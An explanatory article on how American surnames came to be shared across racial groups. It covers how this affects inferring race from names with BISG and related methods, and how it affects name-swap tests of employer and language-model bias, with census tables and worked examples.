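The most common American surnames are shared, meaning that large numbers of people in two or more racial groups have them. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the people who reported the five most common surnames in 2010 were mainly White or Black. Williams, for example, either ranks first on a list of Black surnames or is left off it, depending on how the researcher treats shared surnames. Shared surnames cause problems in experiments and in studies that infer real people's race from their names.

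### How groups came to share surnames

Most Black Americans descend from people enslaved in the South, where White families had mainly English, Scottish and Welsh surnames. Slaveholders usually recorded only a first name for the people they enslaved. The federal slave schedules of 1850 and 1860 mostly listed them by age, sex and colour under the owner's name, without their own names. Many enslaved families used surnames among themselves, sometimes that of an earlier owner. After emancipation in 1865, freed people needed surnames for labour contracts, marriage records, schools and army pensions. Some registered the surname their family already used, some took the last owner's and others chose a new one. The 1870 census was the first to list most of them by name.

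In their autobiographies, Frederick Douglass and Booker T. Washington describe how they got their surnames. Douglass, born Frederick Bailey, called himself Johnson after he escaped from slavery in 1838, but he gave that name up in New Bedford, Massachusetts, because the town already had so many Johnsons. Washington had only a first name until his teacher called the roll, and he chose "Washington" on the spot. He recalled that many freed people thought it wrong to keep a former owner's surname and took another. But most of the new surnames were also English names that White families had.

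Surnames stayed almost entirely White if few of the people who had them lived among enslaved people. In the ranking by Word and colleagues, nine of the ten common surnames with the highest White share are German or Swiss German, such as Krueger, Mueller and Koch, and the other, Novak, is Czech. Most families with these names settled outside the South.

Many Filipinos have Spanish surnames because in 1849 the Spanish governor-general, Narciso Clavería, ordered families in the Philippines to adopt fixed surnames from a printed catalogue of mostly Spanish names. A Filipino American named Santos may have no Spanish ancestry, and the census counts him as Asian. This is probably one reason why Cruz, Reyes and Santos miss a 90% cut-off for Hispanic surnames. *Asian American Ethnic Identification by Surname* (Lauderdale and Kestenbaum, 2000) notes that the Census Bureau had been developing lists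 of Spanish surnames since 1950, but that no list of Asian surnames had won similar acceptance. A researcher who uses a Spanish list to find Hispanic people will also pick up some Filipinos.

Many Native Americans got English surnames from missionaries, boarding schools and government agents. The pressure to adopt surnames increased after 1887, when Congress began dividing tribal land into individual plots and officials wanted family names to identify heirs. Some agents translated a personal name, producing surnames like Whiteplume, while others assigned an English one. The Lumbee of North Carolina had English surnames much earlier.

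Religion can also spread a surname. Joshua Comenetz told the U.S. Census Bureau that Ali is common in South Asia, East Africa and the Middle East, so its American bearers include people whom the census counts as Asian, Black and White. Word and colleagues found that 17.5% of them reported two or more races in 2000, the highest proportion for any of the 1,000 most common surnames.

Marriage and adoption continue to spread surnames across groups. Most American women who marry a man take his surname, so a White woman who marries a Mr. Nguyen usually ends up with a Vietnamese surname. A child adopted from South Korea by White parents usually gets their surname, so an Asian child may be named Olson. Children of mixed couples most often have the father's surname, and their census category depends on how someone in the household fills in the form.

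### The surname Lee

Lee is an English surname, from a word for a clearing, and many Black families in the South have it too. It is also a common American spelling of one of the most frequent surnames in both China and Korea. HowManyOfMe's *How Common Is the Last Name Lee?* gives its racial composition in three censuses:

| Census | People named Lee | Asian or Pacific Islander | White | Black | Two or more races |
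|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 605,860 | 37.83% | 40.09% | 17.41% | 2.30% |
| 2010 | 693,023 | 42.22% | 35.95% | 16.33% | 2.64% |
| 2020 | 695,657 | 43.90% | 33.24% | 15.26% | 4.16% |

Wei and colleagues put Lee second on their Asian list, behind Nguyen. This is accurate for Asian Americans, about 2% of whom were named Lee in 2010, compared with 0.3% of Black Americans and 0.13% of White Americans. But most people named Lee were not Asian, because White people far outnumber Asian people. About 362,000 White and Black people had the name, compared with 293,000 Asians and Pacific Islanders.

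A researcher who assigns each surname to its largest group would have labeled everyone named Lee as White in 2000 and as Asian in 2010, although the surname's composition had shifted by only about four percentage points. The 2010 label would have been wrong for 57.78% of people with the surname, or about 400,000 people.

### How group share varies by place

Even the 2020 figures match few actual places. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) asked a language model for typical Asian surnames, and its list included Lee. They point out that most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black.

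Bayes' rule shows how this happens. Suppose that Lee is as frequent within each racial group in Florida as it is nationally. The national group share then needs only one correction, for the size of the group in Florida. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, give the racial composition of registered voters in six Southern states. In Florida 62.1% were White, 13.6% Black and 2.0% Asian. Among everyone in the 2020 surname file, according to Dasanaike and Imai, the figures were 60.0%, 11.8% and 6.2%. Each national share for Lee is multiplied by the state figure and divided by the national one:

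- White: 33.24 × 62.1 / 60.0 = 34.4
- Black: 15.26 × 13.6 / 11.8 = 17.6
- Asian: 43.90 × 2.0 / 6.2 = 14.2

The remaining groups add 4.9, for a total of 71.1. Dividing each number by the total gives the estimated shares for Florida, and the same steps work for other states:

| People named Lee | White | Black | Asian | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | 33% | 15% | 44% | 8% |
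| Florida voters (estimate) | 48% | 25% | 20% | 7% |
| Georgia voters (estimate) | 34% | 44% | 19% | 3% |
| Alabama voters (estimate) | 49% | 44% | 5% | 2% |

People named Lee are most often Asian nationally, White in Florida and Black in Georgia. An employer in Alabama who judged by local experience would have little reason to assume that an applicant named Lee is Asian, but an employer in a Californian city with many Chinese and Korean families might assume it immediately.

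Like BISG's estimates of race, these figures depend on the assumption that surname and place are independent within each racial group. The assumption would fail here if Florida's Asian voters included unusually few people of Chinese or Korean descent. Chasalow and colleagues give the similar example of one county where Hispanic people more often have surnames of Mexican origin and another where they more often have Cuban ones. They tested for such differences in Florida and North Carolina by turning surnames into embeddings, which place similar names close together. Differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation within a racial group, beyond what chance would produce. The assumption is therefore not exactly true, but departures from it look small on average.

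Rosenman and colleagues compared the racial makeup of surnames in the Southern voter files with that in the 2010 census. The correlation was at least 0.95 for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, but it covers all surnames at once. Garcia is mostly Hispanic and Mueller mostly White in nearly every state, and such names can keep the correlation high even if the makeup of shared surnames varies a good deal by place. As expected, for the same surname, the share of Black people was slightly higher in the voter files than in the census, and the share of Asian people was lower.

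### Assigning everyone to the most probable group

When records do not include race, a common shortcut is to calculate each person's probability of belonging to each racial group and then assign the person to the most probable one. Chasalow and colleagues analyze how this affects an estimated disparity, the difference between two groups' average outcomes.

Imagine that a lender approves 10% of White applicants and 6% of Black applicants, a true gap of four points. The researcher infers race from names. Of the people labelled Black, 30% are in fact White, and of the people labelled White, 10% are in fact Black. The approval rates the researcher sees are mixtures:

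- Labelled Black: 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 10% = 7.2%
- Labelled White: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 6% = 9.6%

The gap has shrunk to 2.4 points. In general,

Estimated gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

where a and b are the proportions of wrongly labelled people in the two labelled groups, here 0.3 and 0.1. The lost part of the gap is proportional to the sum of the two error rates. With two groups, neither rate can exceed one half if everyone gets the more probable label and the probabilities are correct, so the estimate shrinks towards zero but does not change sign. More accurate probabilities would not remove the problem, because the formula already assumes that they are exactly right. The bias comes from rounding them to 0 or 1.

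The result assumes that the outcome is independent of name once race and place are known. In the example, White applicants with the wrong label must have the same 10% approval rate as other White applicants in the same place. The assumption would fail if Black people with distinctive surnames such as Washington fared worse than Black people named Smith. The group labelled Black would then contain too many of those who fare worst, and the estimated gap could be too large. The formula also does not apply directly to a name-swap test, which measures the effect of the name itself on the outcome. In such a test, the closest parallel to mislabelling is a reader who does not infer the intended race from a shared surname.

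Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, reach a similar result for regressions with several racial groups. Each estimated group effect becomes a weighted mixture of the true ones, which pulls the estimates towards the majority group. They then linked the self-reported race of North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. In these data, the errors in inferred race varied with the racial composition and wealth of the area, and were still related to premiums after the usual statistical controls. Estimated disparities could therefore be too small or too large. Some earlier mortgage studies they review also found exaggerated gaps. Estimated disparities should thus shrink when errors are unrelated to the outcome, but real data do not always meet that condition.

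Assigning each person their most probable race also distorts counts. Chasalow and colleagues did this for every registered voter in a Florida file, using the census surname table and the racial composition of each voter's census block. Their assignments overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2.

The surname Johnson shows why the errors do not cancel. In 2010, about 59% of people named Johnson were White and 35% were Black. Using only the surname, the rule counts all of them as White, including 669,000 Black people. It counts everyone named Williams as Black, but by a small margin, since about 48% were Black and 46% were White. In a neighbourhood slightly whiter than the country as a whole, the rule would count every Williams as White too.

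### Leaving out shared surnames

The simplest remedy is to use only surnames that few outsiders have, which leaves out most Black Americans. Chasalow and colleagues measured the loss on the Florida voters. For each racial group they took surnames whose group share in the 2020 census reached a minimum, and kept up to 1,000. They ranked these by within-group frequency minus the surname's frequency in the whole population. By the 2010 figures, Williams scores 1.58 percentage points on this measure and Washington 0.37, so the ranking favours common surnames as long as the group has more than its share of them. The minimum then decides how many shared surnames remain:

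| Minimum group share | Black voters who have a listed surname | People with a listed surname who are Black |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 37% |
| 30% | 33% | 46% |
| 40% | 17% | 61% |
| 50% | 11% | 75% |
| 60% | 7% | 85% |

Raising the minimum from 20% to 60% makes the Black list far more exclusive, but it then covers only one Black voter in fourteen. The same change barely affects the coverage of the other lists, which stays at 28% for White voters and falls from 50% to 49% for Hispanic voters and from 42% to 39% for Asian voters. The researchers settled on 30%, the lowest minimum they tried at which the four lists hardly overlapped. At 20%, 7.0% of voters had a surname on more than one list, compared with 0.04% at 30%.

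Language models also list surnames that several groups share. Chasalow and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, write surname lists of the same length. Its Black list covered 53% of Black voters, but only a quarter of the people with a surname on that list were Black. Of the people with a surname on its Asian list, which included Lee, 17% were Asian. More than a quarter of all voters had a surname on at least two of the model's lists. An experimenter who asked such a model for typical Black surnames would probably get many that White people also have.

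### Weighting by probability

Another remedy is to keep every surname and use all of its probabilities. For a Florida voter named Lee, the researcher adds 0.48 to the White total, 0.25 to the Black total, 0.20 to the Asian total and the rest to the other groups, instead of counting the voter as one White person. When Chasalow and colleagues counted the electorate this way, their estimate of the White share went from 5.8 points too high to 1.4 points too low, and their estimate of the Black share went from 2.2 points too low to 0.8 points too low. The average error across five racial categories fell from 2.3 to 1.0 points.

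Weighting works less well for measuring disparities. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 applicants named Williams, half of them Black and half White, and the lender approves 6% of the Black applicants and 10% of the White ones. The researcher sees only the overall rate of 8%. Every applicant has a weight of 0.5 for each group, so the weighted average is 8% for both and the gap disappears. The method is correct only if race does not affect the outcome among people with the same name in the same place. That assumption is hard to believe for Black and White Americans, who share many surnames, and a study of discrimination cannot start by making it.

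A method called BIRDiE instead assumes that name makes no difference once race and place are known. In a simplified version, suppose that 80% of the people with one surname are Black and 20% are White, and that the lender approves 6.8% of them. For another surname, 30% are Black and 70% are White, and the lender approves 8.8%. If both rates are mixtures of the same two group averages, a 50-point difference in composition produces a 2-point difference in approval, so a 100-point difference would produce the true gap of 4 points. Shared surnames are useful because their racial composition varies, but the answer is wrong if lenders respond to the names themselves.

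The applicants in a name-swap test are fictitious, so they have no unknown race to average over. The closest equivalent is to include many surnames with different group shares and estimate how the response changes as the share rises. This requires many more names, and it works only if readers' impressions follow the census percentages and the surnames differ in nothing else that readers care about.

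### Adding a first name

A first name can settle what a shared surname leaves open. Dasanaike and Imai found that 95% of voters with a listed surname in North Carolina and Florida also had a first name in the Census Bureau's 2020 file. They combine the two with Bayes' rule. Leaving out place of residence, the formula is:

P(race | first name, surname) ∝ P(race | first name) × P(race | surname) / P(race)

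The calculation must divide by the base rate because both group shares already include it. Otherwise, the calculation would count each group's size twice.

Take an imaginary first name whose bearers are 80% Black, 15% White, 1% Asian and 4% from other groups, and combine it with Lee, using the 2020 figures:

| Group | First name | Lee | Base rate | First name × Lee / base rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
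| Black | 80% | 15.26% | 11.8% | 1.035 | 86% |
| White | 15% | 33.24% | 60.0% | 0.083 | 7% |
| Asian | 1% | 43.90% | 6.2% | 0.071 | 6% |
| Other groups | 4% | 7.59% | 22.0% | 0.014 | 1% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 1.203. The probability that the person is Black is 15% given the surname alone and 86% given both names. Nearly all of the change comes from the first name, which would give 80% by itself.

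The formula assumes that first name and surname are independent within each racial group, so that Asian Americans named Lee, for instance, are as likely to have any given first name as other Asian Americans. This is not quite true, because each group contains communities with their own naming customs. In the name Maria Santos, both parts suggest a Hispanic woman, and the formula multiplies the two pieces of evidence. But Asian Americans named Santos are mostly Filipino, and Maria is much more common among them than among Asian Americans in general. The formula therefore underestimates the chance that she is Filipino. Dasanaike and Imai avoid the assumption by training a model on complete names from voter files, which improved predictions more than treating the parts separately.

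First names also helped when Chasalow and colleagues estimated the proportion of each racial group registered as Democrats. Adding first names to the researchers' own list-based method reduced the bias for Black voters from 2.3 to 0.8 points in Florida and from 2.6 to 1.4 in North Carolina. But it increased the bias for one other group in Florida and two in North Carolina.

The disadvantage of using first names in a name-swap test is that readers can infer more than race from them. Most first names indicate gender, since at least 95% of the people with a typical first name are of the same gender, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Many also suggest an age. The Bureau found little overlap between the most popular names for babies born in 2020 and the most common names in the whole population. Parents' choices also vary with education, income and religion, so a reader may take a distinctive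 first name as a sign of social class.

Researchers can limit these differences by choosing first names from the same birth years and from families with similar education. They can also give the Black and White applicants the same surname, chosen from those that both groups share. If one résumé comes from Emily Williams and an otherwise identical one from Lakisha Williams, the surname cannot explain a difference in the response, but the age or class that readers associate with the first names still could.

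## What people and language models infer from a surname

A name-swap test depends on what readers assume when they see a surname, but the census table only describes the people who have it. The test's signal strength is the difference between two name lists in the probability that a reader takes the named person to belong to the group. If 80% of readers think the applicants on one list are Black and 10% think the applicants on the other are, the signal strength is 70 percentage points. Group share can't replace this measurement, because readers may not know the share or may ignore the surname.

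In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 field experiments since 1970 that used names to signal race by mail or online. Researchers had tested how people perceived the names in fewer than one in five of these experiments. More than a third reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a popular list published a year later.

### Adding a surname to a first name

In 2014 and 2015, Gaddis surveyed 7,881 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each respondent read 20 names and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each one. About 30% saw only first names, and the rest also saw surnames from the 2000 census table. The six Black surnames were Washington, Jefferson, Booker, Banks, Jackson and Mosley. The ten White surnames included Becker, Meyer and Walsh, and the four Hispanic ones were Gonzalez, Hernandez, Orozco and Velazquez.

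The table shows how often respondents gave the race that the first name was meant to signal:

| Surname added | Black first names read as Black | White first names read as White |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| Black | 82.5% | 67.9% |
| White | 66.5% | 92.4% |
| Hispanic | – | 17.8% |

With a Black first name, replacing a White surname with a Black one raised the share of "Black" answers by 16 percentage points. With a White first name, the same change lowered "White" answers by 24.5 points. Even if everyone who stopped answering "White" answered "Black" instead, the surname raised "Black" answers by only about 25 points. A Hispanic surname lowered "White" answers by about 75 points, so most respondents let it override the first name.

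The surnames explain part of this difference. On average, 94% of people with the Hispanic surnames were Hispanic, while 65% of people with the Black surnames were Black. The share who were Black ranged from 90% for Washington to 53% for Mosley, so a list containing only Washington might have had a larger effect.

Respondents also seem to have given surnames less weight than the census figures justify. In New York, 84% of children named Latoya have Black mothers, but only 0.5% of people named Becker were Black in 2000. By Bayes' rule, these figures give a woman named Latoya Becker about a 16% chance of being Black. Yet when respondents saw a Black first name with a White surname, they answered "Black" two-thirds of the time. The calculation is rough, since it treats New York births as national and assumes that first names and surnames are independent within each group. But the gap is wide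 enough to suggest that people judge race mainly by the first name.

Darolia, Koedel and colleagues (2016), in *Race and gender effects on employer interest in job applicants*, relied on surnames to signal race and chose generic first names to avoid signalling social class. They sent nearly 9,000 fictitious résumés to employers in seven American cities and found little evidence of racial preferences. According to Wolf (2017), in *Study suggests researchers look more closely at connections between names and race*, the Black applicants had the first names Chloe and Ryan and the surnames Washington and Jefferson. Most of Gaddis's respondents took people with such combinations to be White, and many employers may have done the same. Gaddis points out that two other field experiments from the same period covered many of the same cities but used different names, and that the three had conflicting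 results on racial discrimination.

### Ratings of 600 full names

*Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports three surveys from 2021 in which 4,026 people gave more than 44,170 evaluations of 600 full names. For each name, they chose one of six racial categories and then guessed the person's citizenship, income and education.

The researchers applied a threshold rule to both parts of the name. They took the ten most common first names and surnames that met these cut-offs:

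| Group | Minimum group share, first names | Minimum group share, surnames |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 90% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 90% | 90% |
| Hispanic | 90% | 80% |
| Black | 80% | 45% |

They lowered the cut-offs for Black names because too few passed the higher ones. At the 45% cut-off, Williams qualifies because 47.68% of people with that surname are Black, while Robinson falls short by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The White and Asian surnames should match the first ten on the lists of Aher and colleagues, who applied the same cut-off to the same census file. Pairing each first name with each surname produced 100 names per group. Another 200 names combined the Asian surnames with English first names.

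Respondents did not agree completely about any name. The best-recognised White name was Thomas Wagner, at 93.1%, and the best-recognised Asian name was Wei Li, at 91%. Lakisha Jackson led the Black names with 89.1%, while Julio Perez and Guadalupe Rodriguez tied among the Hispanic names at 87.5%. These names would probably score slightly lower in a new survey, because each had the highest score among at least 100 names and chance will have raised some of those scores. The standard error for Lakisha Jackson is 4.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 98%.

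People correctly identified 85% of names from their own group and 71% of names from other groups. White respondents identified 68% of non-White names, while non-White respondents identified 75% of White names. How well a name signals race therefore depends on who reads it, and an experiment's employers, if mostly White, will probably miss more of the non-White names than a racially mixed survey would suggest. Gaddis found a similar pattern for Black first names, which Black respondents recognised 79.6% of the time, White respondents 75.1% and Asian respondents 67.7%.

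These ratings are less useful for a prompt that contains only a title and a surname. Just over half of people named Jackson are Black, so "Lakisha" probably had a large influence on how people rated "Lakisha Jackson", and nobody rated "Ms. Jackson". *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) is more relevant because it includes ratings of perceived race for 21 surnames, along with 1,000 first names. But the lists of Aher and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues contain 100 surnames for each group, so a researcher who uses either would have to collect ratings for most of the surnames.

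### Class and citizenship

People infer more than race from a name. Elder and Hayes also collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and the ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender.

Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) studied class in particular in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*. In five surveys, 11,530 respondents gave 151,899 answers about 1,000 full names. Three of the surveys are essentially those behind the 2023 dataset, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In those three surveys, respondents on average guessed that people with White and Asian names had at least a bachelor's degree and a roughly middle-class income. They guessed lower education and income for people with Black names, and the lowest for people with Hispanic names.

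Another survey asked 5,631 people only about social class, with answers grouped into lower or working class, middle class and upper class. White names averaged between middle and upper class, and Black names between lower or working class and middle class. Hispanic names averaged slightly below Black ones. Respondents placed a few Black names above the middle class and a few White names below it, but most of the two distributions did not overlap. This survey also helps rule out an effect of question order, because the other three always asked about race before income and education.

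Respondents in the remaining survey knew what degree the person had. They still put people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names when both had a high school degree or a bachelor's degree from a state university. The gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates, but still statistically significant. Adding the same degree to every résumé therefore reduces the class signal without removing it, and an elite degree reduces it most.

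First names that strongly signal race also tend to signal class. Gaddis grouped Black first names by the education of the mothers who chose them. Respondents recognised the names typical of the least educated mothers as Black 91.8% of the time, but those typical of the most educated mothers only 59.5% of the time. A researcher who chooses the most recognisable Black first names will therefore tend to choose names associated with less educated families.

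Surnames may carry less of this signal because parents pass them on instead of choosing them, but surveys of full names cannot measure the difference. Leaving out the first name does remove a cue about age. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most first names strongly suggest an age, and that people are much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as White than as Black.

Respondents in the 2023 dataset were about 20 points less likely to think someone was a US citizen if the person had a Hispanic name rather than a White one. They were more likely to assume that someone with an Asian surname was a citizen if the first name was English.

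### The assumption that names differ only in race

Researchers usually attribute the result of a name-swap test to race, which assumes that the names differ only in the race readers perceive. If "Lakisha" also suggests a low income, an employer who ignores the application may be responding to race, class or both.

One reply is that class associations are part of how racial discrimination works. If an employer rejects Lakisha because he assumes that Black applicants grew up poor, she has still lost the interview because of her race. An experiment that held perceived class constant would miss this part of the discrimination she faces. Crabtree and colleagues describe this as the view that the class signal is a "feature, not a bug".

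Other researchers want to know whether employers would treat Black and White applicants differently if they assumed both had the same class background. These researchers can choose names with similar ratings for income and education. *Validated Names Selection*, a website based on the 2023 dataset, lists these ratings for all 600 names. But if readers usually infer a lower class from a Black name, the Black names that match White ones on class are unusual, and the results may not apply to typical Black names.

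A class signal may also have no effect on the outcome. Crabtree and colleagues cite two earlier papers in which class signals did not influence the people tested. They also caution that asking about class in a survey makes respondents think about it, whereas a hiring manager reading a résumé may never consider what the name implies.

The reply about class is less convincing for associations that the selection rule creates. At a 90% cut-off, most of the Black surnames are West African or Haitian. An employer's beliefs about the class background of Black people in general could harm both Ms. Diallo and Ms. Williams if he recognised them as Black, but a belief about immigrants would harm only Ms. Diallo.

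None of these surveys tested such rare surnames, so any account of what they signal is partly guesswork. The citizenship ratings for Hispanic names suggest that many readers would assume Ms. Diallo was born abroad. It is less certain what race readers would infer, because they might recognise Diallo as an African name but take Desir or Jean-Louis for White French names. Hmong surnames such as Vang and Moua might seem Asian to some readers and merely unfamiliar to others. Yang would probably suggest a Chinese family, since it is also a common Chinese surname. Readers might also differ on class, because some associate immigrants with poverty and others with professional qualifications. A short survey that asked about race, birthplace and class for each surname would settle most of these questions.

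### How accurately language models recognise race

Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, tested six models on registered voters in Florida and North Carolina who had reported their own race. Each state's sample contained 2,500 White, 2,500 Black, 2,500 Hispanic and 2,500 Asian voters, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows each model's accuracy without any information about where the voter lived:

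| Model | Florida, surname only | Florida, full name | North Carolina, surname only | North Carolina, full name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.7% | 82.8% | 68.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 78.2% | 64.5% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 63.7% | 71.2% | 64.4% | 73.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.4% | 75.0% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.0% | 70.7% | 60.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.4% | 69.7% | 60.6% | 72.9% |

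Given only a surname, the best model was about as accurate as BISG, which uses both the surname and the voter's county and was right 68.2% of the time in Florida and 68.9% in North Carolina. Adding the rest of the name raised every model's accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points.

Because the racial groups in the sample are equal in size, these accuracy figures would be different in a sample with the same racial composition as the population. Smith is more common among Black people than among White people, so well over half of the Smiths in a sample with equal groups would be Black if surnames followed the national pattern. A model that answers "White" for Smith is right about most Smiths in the country but would be wrong about most of those in the sample.

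Accuracy also differed by group. Given full names and counties, the six models correctly identified between 90% and 95% of Hispanic voters in Florida, but between 43% and 82% of Black voters. Black voters would probably be even harder to identify from surnames alone, because many of them share surnames with White voters. A name-swap test that uses a weaker model and common Black surnames may therefore give the model only a weak signal of race.

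Location changes how a model interprets a surname. Adding the county to the surname raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by about six points in both states. This fits Crabtree and Chykina's finding that the race a surname implies depends on local demographics. An address on a résumé could have a similar effect, so researchers should test what a surname signals with the address included.

North Carolina's voter file is available online and could have been in the models' training data, which may have raised their accuracy there. Florida's file is harder to obtain, but the results there were similar. Accuracy also varied with the wording of the prompt, ranging from 75.7% to 81.3% across six versions on a sample of 300 Florida voters.

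Dasanaike's *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (October 2026) is a broader comparison of thirty-five models. The best reached 83.8% on US voter files, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG that also uses first and middle names. Two DeepSeek-V4 models, which researchers can download and run themselves, came within one point of that version of BISG in every state when they could reason before answering.

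Asking a model about race shows whether it can infer race from a surname, but not whether that affects its other tasks. A model might correctly identify Mr. Washington as Black but ignore his name when it scores his résumé. It might also refuse to guess his race but still change its answers based on his name, as the tuned models of Wei and colleagues did.

### Differences within a racial group

A model may also treat names from the same census category very differently. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025), in *Name of Thrones*, asked GPT-4o-mini to predict students' maths scores, pay and leadership potential from their full names. They tested 45,000 combinations of first names and surnames. The average predictions for boys were:

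| Names | School maths score | Hourly pay as a research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 | $20.40 |
| Indian | 85.6 | $20.10 |
| White | 84.7 | $20.10 |
| Hispanic | 82.2 | $18.50 |
| Thai | 79.2 | $17.90 |

The census counts people of Chinese, Indian and Thai descent as Asian. In this experiment, a researcher who used only Chinese names would conclude that the model expected more of Asian students than of White ones, while one who used only Thai names would conclude the opposite. The experiment did not include Hmong surnames such as Vang and Moua, but its findings make it risky to assume that they would produce the same results as Chen and Wang.

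First names probably account for some of these gaps. When Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo gave students with Thai surnames Western first names, the model's predictions for them improved. But Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo also cite a 2025 study of 600 surnames by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, in which "legacy" surnames influenced AI models' inferences about wealth and intelligence in the United States and Thailand. A model may therefore infer class as well as race from a surname.

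### Rare surnames and word fragments

A language model may respond differently to a rare surname than to a common one, regardless of the race the name suggests. Williams appears in a model's training text in connection with all kinds of people. Gadson appears much less often, so a few articles about one person can strongly influence what the model associates with the name.

Models also divide text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Developers usually build the list of tokens from sequences of letters that are frequent in the training text. A common surname such as Williams is therefore often a single token, while a rare one such as Manygoats is more likely to consist of several. Some of the fragments may have meanings of their own, like "goats". The division varies from model to model.

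Fragments of a rare surname can also help a model recognise it. Chasalow and colleagues point out that surnames ending in "dez" are often Hispanic and that those starting with "Zh" are more likely to be Chinese. A model could recognise Pierrelouis as French from the two first names in it. But Gadson and Boykins look like ordinary English surnames, and their spelling gives little sign that most people who have them are Black. Two equally rare surnames on the same list may therefore differ greatly in how strongly they signal race.

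In 2021, Wolfe and Caliskan studied first names in four early language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and found that women's names and non-White names appeared less often in the training text. The models' representations of rare names changed little with the surrounding sentence, apparently because the models had learned those names from only a few contexts. Those models are long out of date, and Dasanaike's results show that newer ones have learned a good deal about names.

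However, a name's popularity still affects newer models. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill in a blank by choosing between two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models chose popular names more often than rarer ones and White names more often than others. Popularity had a larger effect than race, but gender and age mattered more than either. If models treat surnames the same way, a researcher who compares common White surnames with rare Black ones could mistake the effect of popularity for racial bias.

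The threshold rule sets up exactly this comparison. With a 90% cut-off, the first surname on each group's list had this many bearers in 2010:

| Group | Surname | Bearers |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | Garcia | 1,166,120 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | Nguyen | 437,645 |
| White | Olson | about 165,000 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | Begay | 17,553 |
| Black | Smalls | 12,435 |

Olson is about 13 times as common as Smalls. The imbalance is much greater between the Hispanic and Black lists, where the first ten surnames average roughly 800,000 Hispanic bearers and about 5,900 Black bearers each. Ranking surnames by frequency within each group largely removes the difference between the Black and White lists, which then start with Williams (1.6 million bearers) and Miller (1.2 million). This does not help with Native American surnames, because the group is small and Begay still comes first.

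American census counts are only a rough guide to how often a model has seen a surname. Diallo is rare in the United States but very common in Guinea and Senegal, so it probably appears often in international news and sports reports, while Gadson has no similar source of additional text. Researchers can instead estimate a surname's frequency from a large collection of web pages. They can also run the name through the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, to count how many tokens it becomes.

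Researchers can also limit rarity when choosing names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* selected the most distinctive names from the 1,000 most frequent first names for each racial group. Another option is to add White surnames that are as rare as the Black ones. If a model treats Smalls and a White surname with 12,000 bearers alike, but treats both differently from Olson, rarity is a better explanation than race. Washington had 177,386 bearers, nearly the same as Olson, so a difference between those two names is unlikely to come from how common they are in the United States.

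## How the choice of list changes the measured bias

Suppose employers score an application 10 points lower when they think the applicant is Black. A name-swap test will show the full 10-point gap only if employers think every applicant with a name from the Black list is Black and no applicant with a name from the White list is. If they mistake some names on the Black list for White people's names, they won't lower those scores, and the measured gap will shrink even though the employers are just as biased.

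### How much the gap shrinks

Let r be the average response to a person whom readers do not take to be Black, and let t be the shift when they do. If the probability that readers take a name to be a Black person's is p, the average response to that name is r + t × p. Averaging over each list and subtracting one average from the other removes r:

Measured gap = t × (average p on the Black list − average p on the White list)

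The term in brackets is the signal strength, so the measured gap equals t times the signal strength.

Few surnames have recognition ratings, so the next table uses census data instead. The percentage of people with a surname who are Black stands in for the probability that a reader will think a person with that surname is Black.

| Black list | White list | Signal strength | Measured gap if t is −10 points |
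|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, Johnson, Smith | Miller, Baker, Murphy | 0.23 | −2.3 |
| Surnames at least 90% Black | Surnames at least 90% White | 0.80 to 1 | −8 to −10 |

The first row uses the top three Black and White surnames in the ranking by Wei and colleagues. On average, 35.1% of people with the Black-list surnames are Black, compared with 12.2% of people with the White-list surnames. The measured bias is therefore less than a quarter of t. With a 90% cut-off, the same employers would appear at least 3.5 times as biased.

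A weak signal also makes the gap harder to detect. The gap shrinks while the random variation in responses stays the same, so the number of responses needed rises with the inverse square of the gap. The lists in the first row need at least twelve times as many responses as the 90% lists.

Dividing the gap by the measured signal strength gives an estimate of t, the response to perceived race. In Gaddis's survey, respondents answered "Black" for 82.5% of Black first names with a Black surname and for at most 7.6% of White first names with a White surname, so the signal strength was between 0.75 and 0.83. If employers in Boston and Chicago recognised names equally well, the 3.2-point callback gap found by Bertrand and Mullainathan implies that t is 3.9 to 4.3 points. The division enlarges the standard error by the same factor, so it does not make the estimate more certain.

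### Whether readers follow the census

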